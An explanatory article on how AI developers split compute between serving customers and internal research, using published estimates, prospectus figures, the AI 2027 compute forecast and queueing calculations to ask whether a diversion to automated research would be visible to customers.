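# Shrinking AI service capacity as a sign that computing power is moving to internal research

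## What is serving capacity, and how do AI developers divide their computing power?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use some of their chips to answer requests from paying and free users, and the rest for research that leads to the next model. When such a company lowers the number of requests customers can send per hour, demand may have outgrown its supply of chips, or it may have moved chips from customers to its own research. Customers can't tell which from the lower limit alone.

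Compute usually means the computing power of AI chips. People measure it in chips, chip-hours, dollars or electrical power. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts often convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, which providers count to measure use. Training sets the model's internal numbers by running it over very large amounts of data. Inference means running the trained model to produce output.

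Serving compute is the compute that a developer assigns to customers' requests, and the serving share is that compute as a fraction of everything the developer has. Serving capacity is the number of tokens per second that the serving compute can deliver:

serving capacity = total compute × serving share × tokens per second per unit of compute

Serving capacity depends on a developer's total computing power, the share used to serve customers, and how much service each unit of computing power provides. New data centres raise the total. Better software raises the service provided per unit, while a larger model lowers it. A diversion, meaning a decision to move computing power from customers to research, lowers the share used to serve customers. Growing demand can also cause a shortage without a change in any of these factors.

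Research compute covers experiments, training runs, the generation of training data, and internal inference, in which the developer runs its models for its own staff and software agents. Inference and serving are therefore different, but published figures tend to blur them. For example, a developer's accounts may put a model's work for customers under one heading and the same model's work for the developer's engineers under research and development.

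Research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from writing code to running experiments and judging the results. The agents that do this work run on chips, so a developer that relies on them will want more compute for itself, and some forecasters expect the share of compute that serves customers to fall for that reason. A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothesised runaway feedback loop in which AI improves AI software and the better software speeds up the next improvement, without additional chips. Since the stock of chips stays fixed in that scenario, the chips that serve customers are one of the few places where research could get more compute.

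At least one developer has described something close to research automation to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", or AI systems that improve their own successors, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. This is one commentator's interpretation of a filing that is also meant to help sell shares.

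### The published divisions

Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry's chips, models and spending. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $1.8 billion on compute for inference, so serving accounted for roughly a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a roughly even split between the two for 2025.

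Shares alone are misleading because the fleet grew so fast over those years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the split of each year's spending also held for the chips at year's end, which is only roughly true, OpenAI's research compute tripled during 2025, from about 280,000 H100-equivalents to about 870,000, even though its share of the fleet fell by about a third. Compute for customers grew much faster over the same period.

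Anthropic supplied the first detailed figures for 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October 2026. A company files this document with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic does not explicitly state how it divides its computing power, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* derives a division from the accounts. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most $2.38 billion of that (27%) went to serving paying customers, and at most another $640 million went to free access. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use.

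| Developer and period | Compute bill | Serving share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $6.8 billion | about 26% | Epoch AI, from press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $16 billion | about 50% | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at most 44% (49% with free users) | Tom's Hardware, from the prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 27% (34% with free users) | Tom's Hardware, from the prospectus |

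The two companies moved in opposite directions, each by 15 percentage points or more within about a year. Anthropic's serving share fell sharply, but its spending on serving paying customers rose 2.3 times because its total computing bill nearly quadrupled. Over the same period its revenue rose fourteenfold, and it told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Someone who knew only that the serving share had fallen might have concluded that Anthropic was diverting computing power from customers, while someone who knew only about the growth in serving and the shortage would have seen ordinary demand.

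The table also shows the most research compute a developer could gain by taking chips from customers. If Anthropic had shut out every user in the first half of 2026, its research compute would have grown by about half. OpenAI's would have doubled, assuming an even split between research and serving.

Other companies disclose less. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), filed a prospectus in May 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it shows that spending on infrastructure and cloud computing grew in 2025 by $1.44 billion under research and development and by $412 million under cost of revenue. These figures exclude chip depreciation and combine the AI laboratory with the social network X, so they don't show what share of computing power is used to serve customers. OpenAI has postponed its listing to next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's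 IPO filing opens the books*. Google and Meta do not publish a split between research and serving for their AI laboratories. Epoch AI says only that Alphabet's accounts "weakly" suggest that Google DeepMind had something on the order of a million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025.

### Inside the research share

At three AI developers, most research compute spending went to work other than the final training runs that produced their released models, contrary to the popular picture of one enormous run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that those runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese developers,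 which disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

The numerator is an estimate. Denain and Wu start from the number of arithmetic operations in a training run and turn it into money:

cost = operations ÷ (a chip's peak operations per hour × fraction of the peak achieved) × price of a chip-hour

The estimates are based on the assumptions that a chip reaches between 15% and 35% of its peak in ordinary pre-training and that an hour of its use costs between $1.50 and $3.00. For some models, the number of operations is also a guess. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated total for final runs. Excluding the Hailuo family from the final runs lowers their share of research spending to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the money MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo still counts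 as research spending. The estimates are reliable enough to show that final runs took a minority of research spending at all three companies, but not to rank the companies.

### How far to trust the figures

The 2024 breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending comes from documents that the company showed investors in September of that year and that journalists then saw. The fourth-quarter figures were projections. The documents listed a $1 billion research compute expense for the year, with the underlying spending spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. This assumption has little effect on the serving share, since assuming three years would have raised research spending to $3 billion and lowered the share from 26% to 23%.

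Estimating the size of a chip fleet takes more steps. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's added power went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, then converts the chips to H100-equivalents by their rated 8-bit operations per second. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives a similar figure of 1.64 million, but for the end of 2024 the two methods differ by about 30% (506,000 against 384,000).

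The power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. Because that source may be unreliable, Epoch AI widens its range to between 842,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. For Google DeepMind, the main uncertainty is its share of Google's huge fleet of chips, which Epoch AI can only narrow to between about a third and two-thirds.

Press reports of spending have held up fairly well. Epoch AI had relied on a report in The Information that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives the prospectus figure for compute and infrastructure as $7.33 billion, which is about 8% higher but covers a slightly broader category.

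Omissions from the totals may matter more than the error bars. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products and cloud service, and OpenAI's figures probably exclude those chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggested that they might add around 25% to OpenAI's total, though Epoch AI's later documentation treats 25% as a high estimate. At that level, counting them would raise OpenAI's 2025 serving share from 50% to 60%. Anthropic pays for the equivalent chips at its cloud partners and includes them in its costs, so the two companies' shares are not quite comparable. None of these fleet estimates measures how busy the chips are, and a developer can have idle chips while customers wait.

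This evidence can show whether a developer gives customers a quarter of its compute or half, but it cannot reveal a shift of a few percentage points. Five per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 87,000 H100-equivalents, while the uncertainty interval for the fleet's size is more than 900,000 wide. The figures also arrive months late, so outsiders cannot follow the division from week to week until developers publish it regularly, as some proposals would have them do.

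### Which chips can change jobs

Anthropic describes its compute in the prospectus as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but does not disclose how it decides the split. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most of the million Amazon-designed Trainium 2 chips then running Anthropic's models did inference. Anthropic used a portion of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when requests picked up. So at least some chips can move between customers and research within hours, and some did so every day.

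Other chips are harder to move. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast links, and the slowest chip holds back the rest. Answering a request usually takes only one server or rack, so developers can spread that work across many sites and several generations of hardware. Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that SpaceX leased to Anthropic in May 2026, seems to illustrate the difference. It combines about 200,000 older Nvidia chips with 30,000 newer ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, this mixture made the site unsuitable for training xAI's Grok models, and Anthropic leased it mainly to ease limits on its customers. The headline is more definite than the article, which gives the mixture as only one possible reason for the lease.

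A site that cannot host a frontier training run can still do research. If nine-tenths of OpenAI's research spending went to things other than final training runs, much of it probably went to jobs that fit on far fewer chips. Generating synthetic data and running research agents are both inference. A server that runs a model for customers could run the same model for the developer's own agents, with little or no change to the hardware or software. Diverting computing power from customers to automated research is therefore the easiest kind of diversion, and poor networking is a much smaller obstacle to it than to a new training run.

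Developers can partly work around the differences between types of chip. Skilled engineers have to adapt software written for Google's chips before it will run on Nvidia's, but Anthropic has built a coordination layer that spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarises a report in Fortune.

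Control over the chips matters more. Epoch AI notes that when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to a developer's model on its own platform, the developer may be unable to reassign those chips to research. It estimates that such platforms accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. If a developer diverts chips to research and its own customers get worse service, customers who use the model through a cloud platform might keep full service, provided the cloud company has chips to spare.

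Chip contracts mostly fix what a developer pays and let it choose how to use the chips. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of that sum is non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage. Chips on those terms cost the same whether they serve customers, train models or sit idle. If customer demand fell, research would be the obvious use for them, and the share serving customers would shrink without leaving any customer worse off. For the SpaceX capacity, however, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could then lose chips that serve its customers without moving any to research.

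## Why might a developer that is automating research take computing power from customers?

A developer that automates its research may find that a chip is worth more running experiments than serving customers. Its contracts mostly leave it free to move chips from customers to research. Whether it would do so depends on how much an extra chip adds to research, how much that chip earns from customers, and how much the developer needs that income to buy more chips.

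### From plentiful researchers to scarce experiments

The two main inputs to AI research are researchers, who think of changes to a model and write the code to test them, and chips, which run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that each input limits how useful the other is. Researchers can't find out which of their ideas work without chips, and there is nothing worth running on the chips if nobody has ideas.

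Skilled researchers are scarce today. If a model could do most of their work, the developer could run thousands of copies of it, and research labour would become plentiful. The developer could not add chips as easily, so more and more ideas would have to be tested on the same machines, and the speed of experiments would limit the speed of research.

In an example from a forum debate about OpenAI's researchers, a team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. If agents make the coding ten times faster and the waiting stays the same, the team gets about 1.8 times as much done. Even instant coding would only double its output. To speed up further, the team could choose smaller experiments or pick them more carefully, but beyond that it would need more chips.

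Tadepalli puts the same idea into a formula that he takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With ten times the labour and the same chips, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. Each additional chip would also add 3.5 times as much progress as before, because in this formula the gain from one more chip is always 0.45 times total progress divided by the number of chips. If a chip still earned the same from customers, the developer would gain by moving chips to research until a chip was worth the same in either use. That happens when research compute has grown in proportion to research labour. Tadepalli likewise writes that a developer whose researchers get faster through AI has a "strong incentive" to scale up its research compute to match.

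A developer could not increase research compute in proportion to labour just by taking chips from customers. Ten times the labour would require ten times the research compute, far more than Anthropic or OpenAI could gain by shutting out every user. Most of the extra would have to come from new chips. If those went mainly to research, the share of compute that serves customers would still fall, even if customers lost no capacity.

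The argument also assumes that a chip's value to customers stays the same while its value in research rises. This may be wrong, because a model that can do a researcher's work can probably do many other kinds of skilled work that companies would pay for. A developer would shift chips towards research only if it expected their value there to grow faster than their value to customers. A developer that believed in a software-only intelligence explosion would expect this.

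Contributors to forums on AI risk have suggested that a developer with this incentive might limit how much outside customers can use its models, if running AI researchers takes a lot of compute. It might also keep its best model for its own staff and never sell it. A developer could have a separate reason to withhold that model, which is secrecy, because rivals can learn from whatever it sells. OpenAI claims that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained models on the output of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI hides the full reasoning of some of its models partly to prevent such copying.

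Developers hold back models stronger than their public ones, at least for a time. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford saying this, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. A gap of a few months between training and release is weak evidence that developers are deliberately withholding models, since they also need that time to test a model's safety and make it cheap enough to sell.

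### The AI 2027 forecast

The most explicit numbers come from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superhuman by the end of that year. *Compute Forecast* models one leading company, based mainly on what outsiders knew about OpenAI, and divides its compute among six uses.

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | First quarter 2027 | Last quarter 2027 |
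|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running research agents | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers ("external deployment") | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring of AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average fleet, H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

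The agents take only 6% of the developer's computing power, which Dean estimates is enough to run about 300,000 copies of a very large model in early 2027. He keeps their share there because more agents would add to an already abundant supply of research labour while using up chips that the experiments need. The experiments' share grows from 4% to 35%, drawing computing power from training runs as well as from customers.

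Dean also expects the customers' share to fall because the company will delay releasing its best models in 2027, when they are so useful to its own researchers, and so will have less to sell. Even so, he projects that the compute serving customers will grow from about 75,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 2 million in 2027. Multiplying his shares by his fleet sizes gives only one drop in the absolute amount, of about a tenth, in the last quarter of 2027, a column he labels "racing".

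Dean calls the part of the supplement that gives these shares "a best guess not an informed forecast", in contrast to his sections on chip production and ownership, and says that it depends heavily on the scenario's rapid progress in AI. It isn't independent evidence that automation shrinks the serving share, because Dean assumed the automation and then worked out how a company would respond.

Dean's guess for 2025 was wrong about the customers' share of computing power. He expected the fleet to average about 1 million H100-equivalents that year, which fits Epoch AI's later estimates for OpenAI. But he expected 30% of it to serve customers, slightly less than in 2024, while Epoch AI has since estimated a roughly even split between research and serving. The customers' share rose by more than 20 percentage points. His forecast for 2027 could still be right, since the automation that drives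 it had not yet happened. But ordinary changes in demand and spending can move the serving share within a year by more than the 15 points that he expects automation to take off it between 2026 and the end of 2027.

Anthropic used at most 27% of its computing power to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026, close to the 28% Dean expected for that year. The match may well be a coincidence, because Dean had OpenAI in mind and expected the share to decline slowly to that level, whereas Anthropic's fell sharply within a year.

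Dean's starting figure for experiments also looks low. He assigns 40% of the company's compute to training runs and only 4% to experiments, whereas Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only a small part of OpenAI's research spending. The categories differ, and Dean may count as training runs many that Denain and Wu count as research. But if experiments already took far more than 4% in 2024, the later rise to 35% would be a smaller change than his table suggests and would take less compute from customers.

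### Why a developer might leave customers alone

Developers use revenue from customers to pay for chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). It must pay most of its future commitments whether or not it uses the chips. A developer that turned customers away would have to cover such bills with investors' money, and investors might not supply it for long.

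Taking computing power from customers therefore means trading later research for research now. Suppose a developer earns $2 from customers for every $1 it spends on serving them (an invented figure). If it uses an hour of chip time for research instead of selling it, it gives up the money to buy two hours later. This makes sense if the developer thinks research today is worth more than twice as much as research later, or if money can't buy more chips soon enough to matter. Most developers in most years would do better to sell the hour and buy two later, but both conditions are more plausible for a developer that is automating its research during a chip shortage.

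Lost customers also go to rivals, who then spend the revenue on chips. Businesses that build products on a model need dependable service, and some of those that leave would not come back. A developer in a close race therefore has a reason to protect its customers, but the race can also lead it to take computing power from them if it believes that a research lead of a few months will be decisive. Dean's "racing" quarter is based on that belief.

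Customers provide data as well as money. A developer can learn from their requests where its models fail and what people want from them, and it can train on some of those requests. Synthetic data can partly replace this user data. Dean expects synthetic data to take more than a fifth of all compute in 2027, which suggests that he doesn't expect a lack of user data to hold back a company that cuts its sales.

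Returns to research compute diminish. In Greenblatt's formula, 50% more compute speeds up software progress by about 20%, and doubling compute speeds it up by about 37%. Anthropic would have gained roughly 20% by closing its whole business in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI roughly 37% by doing the same at its 2025 split of compute between research and customers. In this formula, the percentages don't depend on how many agents a developer has, because the agents raise the pace with and without the extra chips. If chips were a hard limit, so that more ideas could not make up for fewer experiments, the gain would be closer to 50% for Anthropic and 100% for OpenAI. A partial cut in service would bring a fraction of these gains. The formula doesn't count the benefit of using the extra chips for a larger training run.

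How much agents raise the value of a research chip is disputed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Greenblatt guesses that the overall pace of AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had claimed that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed, which Greenblatt reads as a speed-up of about 40 times. On Anthropic's estimate, a large increase in research labour would barely change the pace, so agents alone would give the company little new reason to take chips from customers.

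### Balancing training against inference

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a more formal reason to expect developers to balance the two. A developer can often reach the same quality of answer either by training a smaller model for longer or by training less and using more compute on each request, for instance by generating several answers and picking the best. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that using ten times more of one kind of compute cuts the need for the other by about a factor of ten.

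A lopsided split is then wasteful. A developer that uses 1 unit of computing power for training and 100 for inference could give its users the same quality with 10 units for each, which would cut its total from 101 to 20.

The general rule allows for uneven trades. Suppose that multiplying training compute T by 10^β lets the developer divide inference compute I by 10^α without any loss of quality. At the cheapest division, a small step in either direction saves nothing, so the extra cost of training must equal the saving on inference:

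β × T = α × I

Training should therefore take α/(α+β) of the total. If α and β are equal, training and inference each get half. If α is 2 and β is 1, so that ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of 100, training should get two-thirds. Inference would shrink to a tenth of training only if α were ten times β, and Epoch AI finds nothing that extreme in the evidence on existing techniques.

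Epoch AI notes that this could fail, because the known techniques might reach their limits and developers can't foresee demand as well as the model assumes. More importantly for this question, the model covers only training a product and running it for users, and leaves out experiments and research agents. A developer could keep training and serving in balance while both shrank relative to its research. Dean's forecast for late 2027 fits this pattern, with 20% of computing power going to training runs, 13% to customers, and 63% to synthetic data, experiments and research agents. Epoch AI's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a developer would take computing power from customers to train a bigger product, but it doesn't show whether a developer would do so to run more experiments.

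### Are chips already the bottleneck?

The argument that a developer would move computing power from customers to research depends on a shortage of chips slowing that research. The closest outside look at this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for about eleven weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

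METR attributes about 80% of that acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also saw no sign that compute, algorithms or data would block further progress over the next 12 months. If that is right, Anthropic has no urgent need to take chips from customers. But METR said it had no confidence in its conclusion about bottlenecks, because its understanding of them changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the conclusion either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

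Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit for the acceleration. He argues that a company whose researchers become faster will also buy them more compute, and after allowing for this, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Anthropic's prospectus fits his account of the incentive. The company's spending on research and internal use was about five times higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. It favoured research, as the argument predicts, but its total budget was also much larger, and its spending on customers more than doubled.

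The next constraint may be human review rather than chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported in June that human review of code had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. Extra experiments are worth less while the agents' results and code have to wait for a person to check them.

### What developers report about their own use

The most detailed account of internal use is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). By mid-August, the company's median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers in the top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than the staff worked.

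Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher's use was about $150 a day from June into July, then climbed steeply to $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had just got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model quadrupled the typical researcher's use within weeks, and a jump that large could strain a fixed stock of chips.

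Running the agents is still cheap next to the likely cost of experiments. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, and $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. One forum estimate gives each researcher 2,000 chips for experiments at $2 an hour, or about $35 million a year. The 2,000 chips are an illustration, not a figure any developer has disclosed, and customer prices probably overstate what inference costs OpenAI. Still, the gap supports Dean's guess that running the agents takes far less compute than the experiments they make possible.

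The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also rose, and in August 2026 it was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its compute grew a great deal over the same period. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. This is the central step in the argument that a developer might divert compute from customers to research, but the post does not say that customers lost compute this way.

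Anthropic published its own figures eleven days later in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) reports that over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August. Anthropic rated its model Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

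Dean's forecast for early 2027 implies about 1.3 H100-equivalents per agent, so those 30,000 agents would occupy roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the lowest estimate of Anthropic's fleet. The true figure could be much lower, because Dean assumed an agent that never pauses and possibly a larger model than Anthropic uses, or much higher, because Anthropic counted only the agents on its most-used internal platform.

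One of Anthropic's three proposed measurements is how a developer allocates its compute, but the figures it disclosed cover only the division within research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), safety work received about 6% of the compute for AI research and development in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI itself drove. Neither Mint nor Ghaffary reports any statement from Anthropic about whether customers lost compute to its agents. A company has little reason to volunteer that information, so the lack of a statement is only slight evidence that customers lost none.

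OpenAI's post records one case in which most of the chips taken from one research use were reassigned to others within days. On 7 August, after early signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted the model to research environments with higher security. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. The analysis covers only research workloads, so it can't show whether the remaining 15% went to customers, went to other research or were left unused.

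## How large must a shift be before customers notice?

A developer can reassign chips within days, as OpenAI did inside its research organisation in August 2026. Customers run short only when they request more than the serving capacity, which is total compute × the share used for serving × tokens per second per unit of compute. At a growing developer, total compute is rising and each chip usually produces more tokens per second over time. Both increases can make up for a falling serving share.

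### One quarter of ordinary growth

Suppose a developer gives half its compute to customers, and that half is just enough to serve them. Its total compute grows by a factor of 3.4 each year, while each chip's output stays the same. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing at this rate.

growth of compute in a quarter: 3.4^(1/4) ≈ 1.36

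share at which serving compute stays level: 50% ÷ 1.36 ≈ 37%

The developer could cut the share of its chips that serve customers from 50% to 37% in three months and still run as many chips for customers as before. All the new chips would have gone to research. Serving compute would shrink only if the share fell further.

Now suppose that customers want ten times as many tokens each year, while the share stays at 50%.

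growth of demand in a quarter: 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.78

capacity as a fraction of demand: 1.36 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 0.76

After one quarter the developer can meet only 76% of demand. If demand and the fleet had stayed constant, moving 24% of its serving compute to research would have caused the same shortage. That compute is 12% of the whole fleet, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents for a developer of OpenAI's size at the end of 2025.

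A modest diversion on top of this growth would make the shortage only a little worse. If the share of computing power serving customers also fell from 50% to 45% during the quarter, the developer could meet 69% of demand instead of 76%. Customers would face a serious shortage either way, mostly because of growth.

Real fleets grow in jumps, as new data centres open. In a quarter with no new chips, the same growth in demand would leave 44% of requests unmet even if no computing power moved to internal research.

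The tenfold figure for demand is the less reliable of the two growth rates, because it comes from token counts that mix large models with small ones. Figures from Sundar Pichai's *Q4 earnings call* and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) imply slower growth for one large provider. Usage by Google's developer customers grew from 7 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute in three quarters, or by a factor of about 1.46 each quarter. At that rate, one quarter of growth would leave 7% of demand unmet instead of 24%. But Google also said it was short of supply, so its customers may have wanted more tokens than it could process.

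### A smaller share of a larger fleet

Over several years, growth in a company's computing fleet can far outweigh a change in the share of it that serves customers. In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, the leading company's fleet grows 60-fold between 2024 and the last quarter of 2027, while the share serving customers falls from 33% to 13%.

60 × 0.39 ≈ 24

In this forecast, the serving share falls by more than half while serving compute rises more than twentyfold, so a falling share need not mean shrinking service. Customers would have about 60% less compute than if the share had stayed at 33%, but they couldn't see that difference. They would notice only if their demand outgrew the compute they received, which grows about 2.5-fold a year.

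The forecast has serving compute falling only once, in the last quarter of 2027. The fleet grows by 25% that quarter, so serving compute shrinks only if its share of the fleet falls from 18% to below 14.4%, and Dean forecasts a fall to 13%.

Customers might not notice even this. Dean expects the average model the company runs to shrink from 5 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 2 trillion in the same quarter, while becoming more capable. If customers got the smaller models and each chip's output rose in proportion to the reduction in size, serving capacity would more than double. But if the company delays releasing its best models, as Dean expects, customers might have to keep using the larger, less efficient ones.

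### More tokens from each chip

Rising efficiency makes a diversion even harder to notice. Pichai said that Google cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% over 2025, which means each dollar buys about 4.5 times as much service. If tokens per unit of compute grew at that rate, they would increase 1.46 times each quarter. With a fleet that also grows 1.36 times a quarter, the developer in the worked example would nearly double its capacity in three months. It could cut the serving share from 50% to 45% and still keep up with tenfold annual growth in demand. Serving capacity would start to fall only if the share went below about 25%.

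That calculation is probably too generous. Part of the fall in cost may come from cheaper chips, which are already included in the growth of total compute. Google's newest chip for running models delivers 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation, according to Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). Google also attributes part of the 78% to better utilisation, meaning that its chips are idle less often. This uses up a developer's spare chips, so later shifts are harder to absorb. Costs seem to have kept falling. The Decoder reports that the cost of each answer in AI Mode, Google's AI search feature, has fallen to its lowest level since launch, although Google now uses more powerful models for it.

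Serving capacity can grow without new hardware. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of assigning requests to servers, using 32 chips, a small model and recorded traffic from a real service. The new method handled 14% more tokens per second than the best existing one tested. A developer that made the same gain across its fleet could move about 12% of its serving chips to research and still produce as many tokens for customers.

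Tokens per unit of compute can also fall without any decision by the developer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's latest chips could together have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025, depending on how much text the model had to read for each request. Software agents that work through long documents and code are near the low end of that range. If customers move from short chats to long agent sessions, serving capacity shrinks even if no chips move to internal research.

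Developers can also trade speed for capacity. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, but one read can serve a whole batch of users. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation for requests of moderate length, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips produces more tokens in total as the batch grows, up to about 870 users. Beyond that, adding users only slows everyone down. A developer that runs smaller batches can give up some racks and still serve all its customers on the rest, though each gets text more slowly.

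### When spare capacity is thin

Customers can notice a small diversion while capacity still exceeds demand, because requests don't arrive evenly. The simplest model is a queue with one server, where requests arrive at random and vary in length. Utilisation, u, is the fraction of time the server is busy. On average, u/(1−u) requests are ahead of a new one, including the one in progress, and each takes one average service time to finish.

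average wait = u ÷ (1−u) service times

At 85% utilisation, the wait is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 6 service times. Cutting the server's capacity by 10% raises utilisation to 0.85 ÷ 0.9, or 94.4%, and the wait to 17 service times. Each service time is also 11% longer because the server is slower, so the wait becomes about three times as long. At 50% utilisation, the same cut would raise the wait only from 1 service time to 1.25.

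Waits are longer if requests differ more in length than in this simple model. The general formula in *Clairvoyant* (2026) multiplies the wait by (1 + C²) ÷ 2, where C² is the variance of the service times divided by the square of their average. C² is 1 in the simple model. If it were 3, which is plausible for a mixture of one-line questions and long coding tasks, every wait would double.

Large services have many servers, and a request waits only if all of them are busy. If the chance of that is P, the average wait with c servers at utilisation u is P ÷ (c × (1−u)) service times. When P is calculated with the standard Erlang C formula, the average wait is much shorter with a hundred servers than with one at the same utilisation. In the table, utilisation is 85% before the cut.

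| Capacity removed | Utilisation afterwards | Average wait, one server | Average wait, 100 servers | Chance of any wait, 100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 5.7 service times | 0.005 | 7% |
| 5% | 89% | 8.5 | 0.02 | 21% |
| 10% | 94% | 17 | 0.1 | 49% |
| 14% | 99% | 85 | 0.9 | 87% |
| 15% or more | 100% or more | grows without limit | grows without limit | 100% |

With a hundred servers, a 10% cut makes the average wait about 20 times as long, but few customers would notice because the wait is still only a tenth of a service time. A 15% cut removes all the spare capacity, and the queue grows for as long as demand stays at that level. Small cuts to a pool of servers are therefore hard to notice, but service then deteriorates over a narrow range of further cuts.

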